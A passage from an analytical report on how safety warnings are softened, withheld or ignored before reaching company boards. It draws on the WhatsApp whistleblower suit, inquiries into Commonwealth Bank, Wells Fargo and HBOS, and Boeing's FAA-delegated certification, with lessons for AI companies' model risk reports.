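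An investigator needs different records to find each kind of failure. If a manager rewrote a report, comparing the drafts will show it. If nobody requested a report, there are no drafts, so the investigator has to compare the list of launches with the list of completed reviews. If someone wrote a report but never sent it, it will be missing from the board's files, but the author may still have a copy. A company could truthfully say that it had never altered a safety report even if it had launched several models without one.

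### The WhatsApp complaint

Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. His allegations more closely resemble the edits in the table, but no court has decided whether they are true, and they concern the security of a messaging app, not the dangers of an AI model.

His complaint, which the blog Frank on Fraud reproduced in *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* (2025), describes pressure on the wording, the rating of risks and the survival of reports:

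- In March 2023 a manager told Baig not to put in writing that WhatsApp was failing to comply with a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. The manager said Baig was not a lawyer and worried that the statement could come out in a lawsuit.
- Later that year, colleagues refused to let him edit the papers that executives would read before important security meetings.
- In October 2024 an engineering manager pressed a member of Baig's team to play down the risks of a new login feature in a risk assessment. The team member resisted.
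- After a report that November found that measures against the mass copying of user data were not working, a director ordered its immediate deletion because it would make his team "look bad to leadership".

Baig also says that in January 2024 he told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company's central security team had falsified reports to hide decisions not to fix known risks.

Some of this could have an innocent explanation. Companies often want lawyers to decide whether something breaks a legal order, and a manager might stop an engineer from writing "non-compliant" for that reason alone. If a report was deleted because it would embarrass a team, that is harder to justify.

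By his own account, though, Baig's warnings did reach senior executives. The head of WhatsApp asked him in 2022 for a paper on the app's security problems, and Baig presented his findings to about ten executives that October. He says that a supervisor had called the paper "the worst doc I have seen in my life" and warned that a vice president would fire him for writing it. If the complaint is accurate, the executives received a report close to red, and Baig was punished for writing it. Preventing managers from editing reports would not have protected him.

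Meta denies retaliating against Baig. According to the dates in his complaint, the company dismissed him in February 2025, just over two months after he told Zuckerberg that he had gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reports that the company cited poor performance. CyberScoop reported that Carl Woog, a WhatsApp vice president, said Baig was following "a familiar playbook" in which a dismissed employee goes public with distorted claims. WhatsApp also disputes that Baig was its head of security and says his formal title was software engineering manager.

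In March 2026 a magistrate judge dismissed the case because Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of the Commission's rules, but she left him free to try again (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit*). In September a judge allowed part of a revised complaint to proceed (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). Meta then asked the court to end the case permanently, arguing that Baig still had not shown that the managers he blamed knew about his legally protected reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*).

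On 27 November the judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face the retaliation claim, because Baig had plausibly alleged that they knew of those reports or suspected them (Eslinger, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*, 2026). The ruling means only that his allegations, if true, would support the claim. Because the claim is about retaliation, the case could end without any finding on whether managers altered or deleted security reports.

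### What a fair summary has to keep

Managers can fairly say that boards need summaries. Directors who meet for a few hours can't study every test on every model, and a chief executive who forwarded everything would bury the findings that matter. Someone has to shorten the assessor's report, and that person will leave out things the assessor thinks are important.

A summary can be short and still keep the lead assessor's original rating, her confidence in it and any dissent. The paragraph on Larch could read: "The lead assessor rates Larch red for cyber risk and is 80% confident. The head of safety would rate it amber, because two of the four networks it broke into ran old software. The outside evaluator has not started the required test."

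If the board report includes the original rating, directors can see that a manager disagreed with it and, over a year, count how often managers turn red into amber. The assessor's confidence helps them decide what to do next. If she is 55% sure of the red rating, another week of testing may settle the matter, but if she is 95% sure, the company probably needs better safeguards. The recorded dissent shows directors whom to question and about what. The head of safety can still make his case for amber alongside the original rating.

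Keeping the assessor's original rating also weakens the incentive in Prendergast's model to report what the manager expects, but only if the manager doesn't control her pay. If he does, she may still choose amber because he expects it, and the board will receive that as her original rating. The directors could guard against this by asking her which test results would have made her choose red.

A written record of every disagreement has drawbacks too. Lawyers may object that a plaintiff could use it in court, a worry Baig attributes to his manager. An assessor who knows that directors will read her exact rating may exaggerate it to get their attention. And if every board paper carries a dissent, directors will learn to skip the dissents. A company could reduce this last problem by including a dissent only if it would change the colour.

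## What did inquiries into banks find about bad news?

Investigators of bank scandals have read the kind of board papers and emails that AI companies rarely publish, so they could check whether a warning reached the directors, and in what form. At Commonwealth Bank of Australia, most of the directors responsible never read the red reports that the bank's own auditors wrote. At Wells Fargo, an executive and her risk officer withheld a number that the directors had asked for. The British bank HBOS dismissed its head of regulatory risk, and he and the bank disagreed about why.

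### Three red reports at Commonwealth Bank

In August 2017 APRA, which supervises Australian banks, set up an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank after a run of scandals. Most recently, AUSTRAC, the country's financial crime agency, had sued the bank over its controls against money laundering. The inquiry's three panel members interviewed directors and staff, surveyed employees, and read the minutes and papers of the board and its committees.

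The bank's internal auditors also used colours, and Red was their most serious rating. In *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018) found that the auditors had issued three Red reports on money-laundering controls. The first came in 2013. In the second, in 2015, the auditors noted that work on a problem from the first had not progressed because nobody owned the process. In the third, in September 2016, they warned that significant problems from both earlier audits remained. Nobody seems to have softened these ratings, and the panel thought the wording of the third report was unambiguous.

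Yet most members of the board's audit committee did not read the reports. The bank did not routinely give them copies, and members other than the chair rarely or never asked for them. They relied on a summary that the auditors prepared and discussed with them. The executives who had to fix the problems did not normally appear before the committee to explain delays.

The warning was also slow to reach the risk committee, which was supposed to judge how much danger the bank was in. The audit committee discussed the second Red report in August 2015 but did not formally refer it to the risk committee. The risk committee's papers did not reflect how serious the matter was until November 2016, 15 months later. Members who sat only on the risk committee could not recall receiving any of the Red reports on money laundering.

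A Red audit at Commonwealth Bank was weaker than a red report on Larch would be, because it didn't stop any work. Managers received a list of repairs with deadlines, which they could extend without asking the audit committee.

### Good news and averages

The panel also looked at how executives presented problems to directors, and found less softening than the scandals might suggest. It identified no systemic problem, but it described three instances:

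- An update to the audit committee on an outside review of the bank's controls passed on essentially only the positive findings.
- A paper for the risk committee admitted gaps in the controls but reassured directors that the process was largely working, on the strength of one example.
- According to interviewees, managers filtered messages to the board of a subsidiary to keep their own options open.

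Three instances don't show how often this happened, because the panel studied only some incidents in detail and could not have found a warning that someone had decided not to write down.

Directors made it easier to bring them good news than bad news. Some interviewees told the panel that the environment was rather "intimidating" and that very clever, optimistic executives were hard to challenge. The chair of the risk committee and the chief risk officer worked so closely that others on the committee suspected the real meeting had already taken place. Directors and senior leaders still thought highly of the bank's governance, and some called the audit committee "slick" and "world class".

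Bank-wide averages also hid problems with particular risks. In December 2017, 11.7% of the bank's key controls over its most serious risks were marginal or unsatisfactory, slightly above the bank's 10% warning level. The figure was over 20% for both security and resilience. Until that October, the risk committee received only bank-wide measures of weak or untested controls, so its members could not have seen which risks were worst.

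### More reports, slower repairs

Commonwealth Bank's former chief executive encouraged staff to speak up through a campaign called SpeakUP. The number of problems that staff identified rose by 24% in 2016, but the panel's figures show that the bank did not fix them any faster.

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Average time to resolve the most serious problems | Rose from 200 to 275 days in the three years to June 2017 |
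| Open serious audit problems with at least two deadline extensions | More than 25% in October 2017, among audits with an unsatisfactory result |
| Audit problems that business units closed without fully dealing with the risk | 12% in the first half of 2016, 8% in the second |
| Money-laundering problems closed without fully dealing with the risk | Four of the five in an audit report of December 2014 |

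A problem that managers close too early is a watermelon, since the bank's records show it as fixed while the risk remains. In one case, managers learned of weak controls in December 2011 but did nothing until APRA required them to act a year later. They ended the repair project in January 2015, although the auditors had found too little evidence that some of the problems were fixed. They restarted it only after a Red audit report prompted them to that October, and the bank did not confirm the repair until March 2018, more than six years after managers learned of the weak controls.

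A warning can fail when nobody has to decide what to do about it, as happened with the bank's credit card insurance. The bank noted problems with the product in 2013, and its auditors identified mis-selling in 2015. Executives disagreed about how to respond, and their committee never settled the argument because it could only advise the chief executive. In March 2018, the bank announced that it was withdrawing the product.

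An AI company that asks its staff to report more dangers could end up in the same position. If nobody has the time and authority to act on the reports, they pile up, and each one gets less attention.

### The standing and pay of risk staff

Interviewees told the panel that the staff who dealt with operational and legal risks did not have much influence. Colleagues saw risk management as a low-priority administrative task, and APRA had noticed in 2015 that risk staff seldom challenged the business. Risk teams were understaffed, and in some units they spent their time doing the business's checks instead of reviewing them.

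Risk staff also had no veto over some important decisions. They had to approve new products, but most projects that changed an existing part of the bank could go ahead without their approval, even if those projects materially changed the bank's risks. An AI company would leave a similar gap if it required approval for each new model but not for giving an existing model access to new tools.

Managers with less power were less sure that the bank would protect them if they spoke up. In the panel's staff survey, 95% of executive general managers were confident that they would be protected if they confidentially reported misconduct or other risks, compared with 68% of middle managers. The panel reviewed some whistleblowing cases and found that the bank had handled them properly. Middle managers may have been too pessimistic, or they may have been thinking of smaller punishments that would not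 appear in a whistleblowing file.

Executives had little to fear from a bad risk rating. Laker and colleagues concluded that pay had "little sting" for senior managers when risks were badly handled, at least until AUSTRAC sued the bank. The management committee that considered cutting bonuses struggled to hold anyone responsible. In one case it heard that the process was too complex to hold any person or team accountable. In September 2017 the committee decided that it would no longer accept this excuse.

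In August 2016, one senior leader objected to cutting pay over an audit, writing "I find it difficult to 'punish' people for a red audit" and pointing out that nothing had gone wrong. The objection has merit, because if a Red audit automatically costs a manager his bonus, he has a strong reason to press the auditor for an Amber one. A bank can reduce that pressure by cutting his pay for failing to fix the problem on time instead of for the rating. After a risk failure, Commonwealth Bank's New Zealand subsidiary did cut one general manager's bonus to zero, and it also penalised its chief executive and chief risk officer.

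### The number Wells Fargo's directors asked for

Wells Fargo set branch sales targets that its own leaders often expected only half of its regions to meet. Under this pressure, some employees opened accounts that customers had not authorised. When the scandal broke in September 2016, the bank's independent directors hired a law firm to investigate. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) draws on the lawyers' interviews with 100 people and their search of more than 35 million documents.

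Wells Fargo staff had identified the problem as early as 2004, when an internal investigator counted 63 cases of employees manipulating sales in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. By 2013 the retail division was dismissing about 1,000 employees a year, or 1% of its staff, for sales misconduct. John Stumpf, the chief executive, saw this as good news because he took it to mean that 99% of employees were behaving properly.

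The 1% included only the people the bank caught. If it caught one offender in five, 5% of its staff were breaking the rules each year. It also dismissed different people every year, so the share who broke the rules at some point must have been higher. Executives could honestly report the 1% and still badly mislead the board about how widespread the misconduct was.

Directors first saw sales misconduct listed as a noteworthy risk in February 2014, after newspaper articles about it. The board's risk committee later asked how many people the whole division had dismissed. The paper it received in May 2015 mentioned 230 dismissals but gave no total. The bank dismissed 1,327 people for such violations in 2014 alone. Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, had challenged the internal investigators' figures, and because of this a report to the committee omitted those figures. In October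 2015 the head of the division, Carrie Tolstedt, presented the matter to the full board, and many directors thought she played it down.

Russ Anderson's position made this easier. She reported directly to Tolstedt, whose division she was supposed to check, and had only a weaker, "dotted-line" connection to the central risk staff. The bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could not order the division to change anything and could only try to persuade Tolstedt or take the matter to the chief executive and the board. When a regional head, Lisa Stevens, told him about unrealistic sales targets in 2012, Tolstedt ordered her to stop talking to him. Loughlin told Stevens that the order was ridiculous, but he had no power to overrule it.

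Some of the best evidence comes from emails written before the scandal broke. Michael Bacon, the head of corporate security, wrote in 2012 that the data showed a worrying trend and that his staff needed to keep escalating it. Russ Anderson complained that Bacon was making things look "so much worse than it is". She also once wanted to describe the current state of sales practices aloud instead of on slides, because regulators would read the slides.

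The investigators thought Tolstedt and Russ Anderson probably wanted to deal with the problem on their own terms, not to encourage misconduct. If so, a manager may soften bad news because she is confident she can fix the problem before her superiors need to know how bad it is.

### How far to trust Wells Fargo's account

The directors who commissioned this investigation had a stake in its conclusions, because they looked less responsible for failing to act if Tolstedt had misled them. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) criticised the investigation as independent in name only, and noted that an adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors who oversaw it. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that it largely ignored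 the board's own part in the scandal. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, and her lawyers rejected the findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017).

The directors' own chronology partly supports the critics. The board said it learned only in September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years. But in May 2016 its audit committee had received accurate figures for 2014 and 2015, which totaled 2,287 dismissals (1,327 + 960). Some directors therefore knew four months before the scandal broke that there had been roughly ten times as many dismissals as the 230 in the earlier paper. The directors admitted that they should have demanded more detailed plans and pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt.

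Evidence from outside the bank has since supported the main finding about the May 2015 figures. In 2023 Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. According to the US Department of Justice, she had helped prepare a memorandum in May 2015 that left out the dismissal figures, and the bank gave it to its regulator.

The penalties were large but came late. Stumpf forfeited about $41 million in unvested shares, and the bank decided to take back another $28 million it had already paid him. Tolstedt lost unvested shares worth $19 million and options worth about $47 million. Wells Fargo (2017) announced that these penalties and the cuts to other executives' pay totaled more than $180 million. The bank also dismissed Russ Anderson and three other executives in February 2017. In 2020 Stumpf accepted a $17.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from banking.

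The directors were more lenient with executives who had challenged the sales targets in good faith, a rare example of a bank giving people credit for raising bad news. But the heads of risk and audit lost their 2016 bonuses along with other senior leaders, even though Loughlin had raised concerns and had little power over the division. A chief risk officer who expects to share the blame has a reason to escalate sooner, but he may prefer to know less about problems if escalating them won't protect him.

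### Paul Moore and HBOS

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS until the bank dismissed him in late 2004. In February 2009, after the bank had needed a rescue, he told a British parliamentary committee that he had warned its board that the bank was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. He said the chief executive, James Crosby, had removed him and replaced him with a sales manager who had no background in risk.

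HBOS replied that Moore had lost his post in a reorganisation, and that the accounting firm KPMG had investigated his allegations and found no merit in them. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so it was not disinterested. Moore had settled his legal claim against the bank, so no tribunal ruled on why he was dismissed. Crosby denied the allegations but resigned as deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator the day after they became public.

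In *An accident waiting to happen* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards called the risk function at HBOS "a cardinal area of weakness". It found that risk staff had lower status than the divisions they were meant to check. This supports Moore's description of the bank, but it doesn't show that HBOS dismissed him for his warnings or that heeding them would have saved the bank. Moore worried mostly about how HBOS sold products to consumers, whereas its heaviest losses came from lending to companies.

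### Five rules for banks

Regulators have since written rules that address several of these weaknesses. The table gives the main examples.

| Rule | Where it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The pay of control staff must not depend on the results of the units they check | EU and UK | In force since 2011 |
| Managers cannot remove the head of risk without the board's approval | EU | In force since 2014 |
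| Banks must hold back at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who take large risks, and be able to cancel or reclaim them | EU | In force, with a minimum delay of four years since the end of 2020 |
| Each senior executive must have named responsibilities | UK and Australia | In force in the UK since 2016 and in Australia since 2018, where a broader law replaced the first one in 2024 |
| A non-executive director must oversee whistleblowing | UK | In force since 2016 |

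The first rule removes a risk officer's share in the profits of the business she checks. If her bonus is 10% of her division's profit, a warning that cuts that profit by $1 million costs her $100,000. If her bonus depends instead on how well she assesses risks, the warning costs her nothing directly. But someone still has to judge her assessments. If that person is the head of the division, as it could have been for Russ Anderson, the formula for her bonus matters much less than who applies it. Wells Fargo dealt with this by moving 4,100 risk employees from its business units to the central risk organisation in 2016, and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017.

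If the board must approve the removal of a chief risk officer, the chief executive has to explain the decision to people he doesn't manage. This protection depends on the board's willingness to question him. It doesn't protect junior risk officers, or a chief risk officer who resigns because everyone ignores her. Laker and colleagues recommended a similar rule for Commonwealth Bank's head of compliance, and direct access to the board.

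Deferred pay makes it easier for a bank to penalize an executive when a problem surfaces years later, because the bank can cancel shares she has not yet received instead of trying to recover money she may have spent. However, once she has hidden a problem, the threat of losing years of pay gives her a stronger reason to keep hiding it. Deferred pay therefore works best if she loses less by confessing early.

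Pressure to meet targets may have been a stronger motive than money. Wells Fargo's lawyers reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had been dismissed or had resigned over sales misconduct, and found that the employees often blamed this pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses. The employees may have thought that pressure was a better excuse than greed, but interviews and other documents supported their account. Reforming bonuses without reducing the pressure might therefore have changed little.

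Making named executives responsible for particular risks is meant to prevent the argument, heard by Commonwealth Bank's bonus committee, that a failure was too complex to be anyone's fault. Australia's original law required each bank to give the regulator, APRA, a map of which executive was accountable for which risk, and APRA could disqualify executives who fell short. But an executive who knows she will be held responsible for a failure may try harder to keep it from being recorded.

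When a director oversees whistleblowing, employees can raise concerns without going through their managers, and the board has someone to question if nobody does. This helps less when someone only rates a risk red, because that person isn't making a complaint.

### Did the changes last?

Commonwealth Bank agreed with APRA in 2018 to carry out the panel's recommendations. By then, audit committee members had already begun receiving the full text of Red reports and of significant Amber ones. The bank later hired Promontory, a consulting business owned by IBM, to judge whether its reforms had lasted. Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (January 2026) concluded that they had in all 15 areas it examined. It found that leaders still supported the changes and that the bank had continued to refine its risk practices.

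This is encouraging, but Promontory had been the official independent reviewer of the original reforms and had declared them complete and effective in 2021. A finding that they had since failed might have cast doubt on its own earlier work. Its staff attended several risk committee meetings and interviewed people at the bank, but they relied on the bank to give them accurate information, and the bank checked a draft for factual errors.

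The published summary also doesn't update the most useful numbers from 2018: how many days the bank takes to resolve a serious problem, how often managers close one too early, and what share of middle managers expect protection if they report misconduct. That share was 68% in 2018. If it had risen to 90%, that would be better evidence than any general statement about culture. Promontory wrote that outcomes rather than documents would show whether the reforms had succeeded. It also warned that financial success can dull a bank's attention to risk.

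In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banks on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive paid nearly as much as the chief executive, and if its board's risk committee was experienced and active. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, less risk of extreme losses, and better profits and share returns.

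A correlation like this could arise even if risk officers made no difference, because cautious banks may both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk officers. Suppose 10% of 50 cautious banks and 30% of 50 bold ones suffer a large loss. Forty of the cautious banks and ten of the bold ones have strong risk functions, which have no effect. The banks with strong functions would suffer 4 + 3 = 7 large losses, or 14%, and the others would suffer 1 + 12 = 13, or 26%. A researcher who didn't know which banks were cautious might conclude that a strong risk function nearly halves the chance of a large loss.

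Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by controlling for other differences between banks and following them over time. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. That makes a real effect more plausible, but directors who became more cautious might have both strengthened their bank's risk function and cut its risky lending. The study also measured the rank and resources of risk staff, not whether their reports reached the board without being softened.

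### Where banks differ from AI companies

Banks need a licence, and their supervisors can inspect them and demand changes. Commonwealth Bank's directors paid much more attention to old, unresolved problems only after APRA, Australia's banking regulator, reviewed the bank in December 2015 and required it to report those problems to the board. American AI companies don't need a licence to train or release a model, so if their directors ignore a red report, a regulator is less likely to raise the problem with them later.

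Banks also have records of many thousands of loans that went bad, which they can use to check whether a lender's risk ratings were too favourable. AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes caused by their models. The closest parallel to AI is therefore money-laundering controls, the part of banking that Commonwealth Bank handled worst. Its directors understood credit losses well, but money laundering had not cost the bank much before AUSTRAC sued. One person the panel interviewed said that people at the bank assumed its controls were satisfactory because losses had been low.

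A breach is also usually easier to recognise at a bank. Whether a customer authorised an account, or whether the bank sent a required report to AUSTRAC, is a question of fact. But Anthropic and METR could reasonably disagree in November 2026 about whether Anthropic's models had crossed its threshold for automated research. An AI executive who wants a milder rating can therefore often argue about what the threshold means, whereas Tolstedt's division had to keep a number out of a report.

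## What happened to Boeing engineers who certified Boeing's aircraft?

Some Boeing employees, whom the company calls unit members, judge its aircraft before customers get them, much as safety staff at an AI company judge its product. Unit members make their findings on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States. Acting for a regulator should make it easier for them than for AI safety staff to say no. Investigators have examined whether it did, both before and after two crashes that killed 346 people.

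### How a Boeing employee comes to act for the FAA

The FAA has to approve the design of a new aircraft, and each aircraft built to that design needs a certificate that it is safe to fly. The agency has too few engineers to check everything itself, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to qualified employees of the manufacturer. Regulators in other countries do the same.

Suppose a Boeing engineer tests a new wiring layout and writes up the results to show that it meets a fire safety rule. A unit member, who is also paid by Boeing, then decides whether it does. If the unit member finds that it doesn't, she has in effect made a red report, because Boeing can't get approval until it fixes the wiring or the FAA disagrees with her.

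The rules are meant to separate her two roles. While she is making a finding, she is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), the report of a panel Congress ordered after the crashes. Boeing must give her enough authority to do the work and must prevent her other duties or anyone's interference from affecting it. But Boeing still decides her salary and promotions.

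One advantage of delegation is that Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any government inspector could. US airlines also had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers' employees were doing much of the certification work. That record is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks, because airliners stay in service for decades and the FAA had approved many of the designs long before that period.

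### How the FAA delegated the 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed the FAA's handling of delegation as well as Boeing's engineering. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, but later delegated those too.

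The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 24 engineers to oversee about 1,500 unit members, and those engineers also had their own certification work. A month before the approval, three unions representing FAA staff warned that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a company with a lot of money at stake will always make the right finding.

Unit members also had trouble reaching the FAA, because Boeing's internal procedures let them contact the agency directly only on narrow technical points. The committee found several cases in which unit members raised a safety problem inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. It thought that telling the FAA might have prevented the crashes.

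The Democratic staff who wrote the committee's report were investigating an agency run by a Republican administration. But they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and a separate technical review by aviation authorities made very similar criticisms of the FAA's staffing.

### The 2016 survey on undue pressure

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its unit members about undue pressure. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 people took part, and 39% of the unit members who responded believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80% had experienced it more than once, or about 31% of the unit members who responded (0.39 × 0.8). In their comments, they mentioned heavy workloads, schedules, and confusion between acting for the FAA and serving as Boeing's own experts.

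When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39% who had felt undue pressure, he pointed out that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report it. If both figures cover the same people, at least 36% (97 + 39 − 100) had felt pressure and knew how to report it. That is more than nine-tenths of those who had felt pressure, so a lack of training can't have been the main problem.

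The survey doesn't show how common the pressure was among unit members who did not reply. If Boeing had 1,500 unit members in 2016 and exactly 520 responded, about 203 reported pressure. The true share could be anywhere from 14%, if nobody else had felt any, to 79%, if everyone else had. The survey also measured what people believed had happened to them, and it can't show how many gave in and approved something they should have rejected.

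The FAA opened two investigations, one in June 2019 and one in March 2020, into possible violations in the work it had delegated to Boeing. Both also concerned undue pressure, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in a letter from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

### A warning that reached every director

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington. He wasn't a unit member, but in the summer of 2018 he came close to making a red report on the whole factory when he told Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, that schedule pressure and exhausted workers were endangering safety. He recommended pausing the production line.

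Pierson says that when he told Campbell the military would stop in such a situation, Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson took early retirement that August. By early September, according to The Seattle Times, the factory was about 31,000 jobs behind schedule, where a job is a single task such as running a test or installing a part. Some work groups had also asked for a pause, but their managers refused because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price.

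After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Muilenburg and to Boeing's lawyers. In February 2019 he sent a four-page letter to every board member. None of them replied, and the second crash happened less than three weeks after he sent it.

Pierson sent this report to the directors himself, so nobody could have softened it. Even so, Boeing did not slow production, as Muilenburg later confirmed in testimony, though he said it had added quality checks in response to Pierson's concerns. The crashes suggest that the directors should have wanted to know more, but they don't prove that Pierson was right to ask for a stop, because the committee found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to either crash.

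### What Boeing and Congress changed

In February 2021 the Transportation Department's Inspector General concluded that Boeing's structure for delegated work did not ensure that unit members were independent enough. By then Boeing and Congress had begun to change the system.

| Year | Change | What it was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Boeing opened Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports | Let staff raise safety concerns, and later complaints of undue pressure, without going through their manager |
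| 2020 | Congress banned supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with unit members | Make individual managers liable to fines, in addition to the company |
| 2021 | Boeing separated the administration of the unit from its design engineers and business units | Stop the managers who build an aircraft from running the people who certify it |
| 2022 | Boeing appointed an ombudsperson for unit members | Give them a neutral person to consult about problems at work |

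The ban was part of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which also stopped manufacturers from forbidding unit members to talk to the FAA. The act defines interference as blatant behaviour, such as threats or harassment, meant to sway a unit member's work, or as giving her other duties that conflict with it. A manager who shouts at a unit member until she signs would clearly be breaking the law, but one who punishes her with a smaller raise would be much harder to catch. The act extended protection against retaliation to employees of aircraft manufacturers, but she would still have to show why her raise was small.

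Boeing's board also set up a permanent committee on aerospace safety in 2019. That year, all the company's engineers began reporting up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. In 2020 the board gave itself the power to take back bonuses from executives whose negligent supervision allowed a serious safety violation.

### What the expert panel found in 2024

The 2020 act also created the panel, which worked from March 2023 to February 2024. Its members included safety specialists from NASA and the FAA. They reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and the results of seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions. They also interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, from line workers to a Boeing director, for at least an hour each.

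The panel thought the 2021 reorganisation had reduced opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them, and that Boeing was telling its staff clearly that unit members were independent. But the company could still punish a unit member through her salary or her furlough ranking, the order in which it would send staff home if work ran short.

Even a slightly smaller raise can cost a unit member a lot of money over time. Suppose she earns $150,000 and rejects a design shortly before her pay review. If her manager then gives her a raise of 2% instead of 4%, she loses $3,000 in the first year. Because later raises build on her salary, she loses at least $30,000 over ten years if nobody makes up the difference.

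Some unit members told the panel that after they raised concerns about interference or retaliation, their leaders treated them differently or they received new assignments they had not requested. Others feared that an unwelcome finding would limit their careers. The annual audit of how well each engineer performed the FAA's work made this worse, because it involved the company supervisor who also controlled the engineer's pay and career.

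Parts of the reorganisation changed little. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to their old ones. The written procedures the panel reviewed also still described the old structure.

A manager who decided employees' pay, promotions and discipline could also investigate safety reports, including reports from within his own chain of command. The panel found that this made some employees hesitate to report anything. Employees also doubted that Speak Up was anonymous, and preferred to tell their manager.

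Telling a manager may be the quickest way to get a loose bolt fixed, and it suggests that many employees trusted their managers. But the panel could not verify that Boeing systematically recorded and resolved concerns raised this way. A spoken concern also leaves investigators no drafts to compare if the manager softens it.

Stricter rules against interference also made unit members and other engineers reluctant to discuss compliance with one another. When such a discussion grew heated, some people took it for interference. If an engineer avoids the unit member until his design is finished, he will learn about a mistake when it is expensive to fix, and the unit member will face more pressure to approve the design.

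The panel's findings are credible in outline but hard to quantify. It reported what "some" unit members said without giving a count, so the number who had unwelcome changes of assignment may be five or fifty. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel asked Boeing for data on whether the company's measures to support the unit were working. Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring this.

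### Five points out of 116

The panel also examined Boeing's executive pay incentives. In 2022, the company's performance earned executives an annual award of 116% of the target. Operational performance contributed 15 of those 116 percentage points, and product safety accounted for a third of the 15, or 5 points. Safety therefore made up about 4% of the award.

An executive with a target award of $1 million would have received $1.16 million, including $50,000, or 5 points, for product safety. Suppose she could have protected those 5 points by stopping a production line to fix a defect, but the stop would have lost her 8 points on the company's other measures. Stopping the line would have reduced her award by 3 points, or $30,000. She might well have stopped it anyway, out of concern for passengers or her reputation, but she would have had a financial reason not to.

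The 4% somewhat understates the role of safety in executives' pay. The board's safety committee also advised on each executive's individual performance, and the board could take back bonuses after a serious violation. A separate long-term award required executives to complete training in Boeing's safety management system, although completing training does not necessarily improve safety. In March 2024, a few weeks after the panel reported, Boeing announced that safety and quality would count for more in its bonuses.

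### The aircraft a unit member would not approve

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA investigated production at Boeing and its supplier from September 2023 to February 2024 and found hundreds of quality system violations.

The FAA also found that a unit member had determined that a 737 MAX did not comply with the applicable standards, and that a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressured the member to sign off on it anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines totaling $3,139,319 for this and the other violations, which it said was the most the law allowed.

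This is stronger evidence than the survey or the panel's interviews, because the regulator made a finding about a specific aircraft and a specific decision. The incident also happened after Boeing had set up the portal, the separate reporting line and the ombudsperson, and after Congress had banned supervisors from interfering. Those changes evidently did not stop someone from trying to interfere. They may still have helped the unit member resist or report the pressure, but the FAA's announcement leaves out whether he or she signed, who reported the incident, and what happened to either employee afterwards.

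Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026, but this became public only in September, when the FAA told Reuters. Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) also quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had called such fines "easily absorbed as the cost of doing business". The size of the fine supports his view. By the summer of 2026 the FAA was letting Boeing build 47 of these aircraft a month. Spread over one month's production at that rate, the fine comes to about $67,000 per aircraft, and only part of it was for pressuring the unit member.

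### Why the FAA gave the final check back to Boeing

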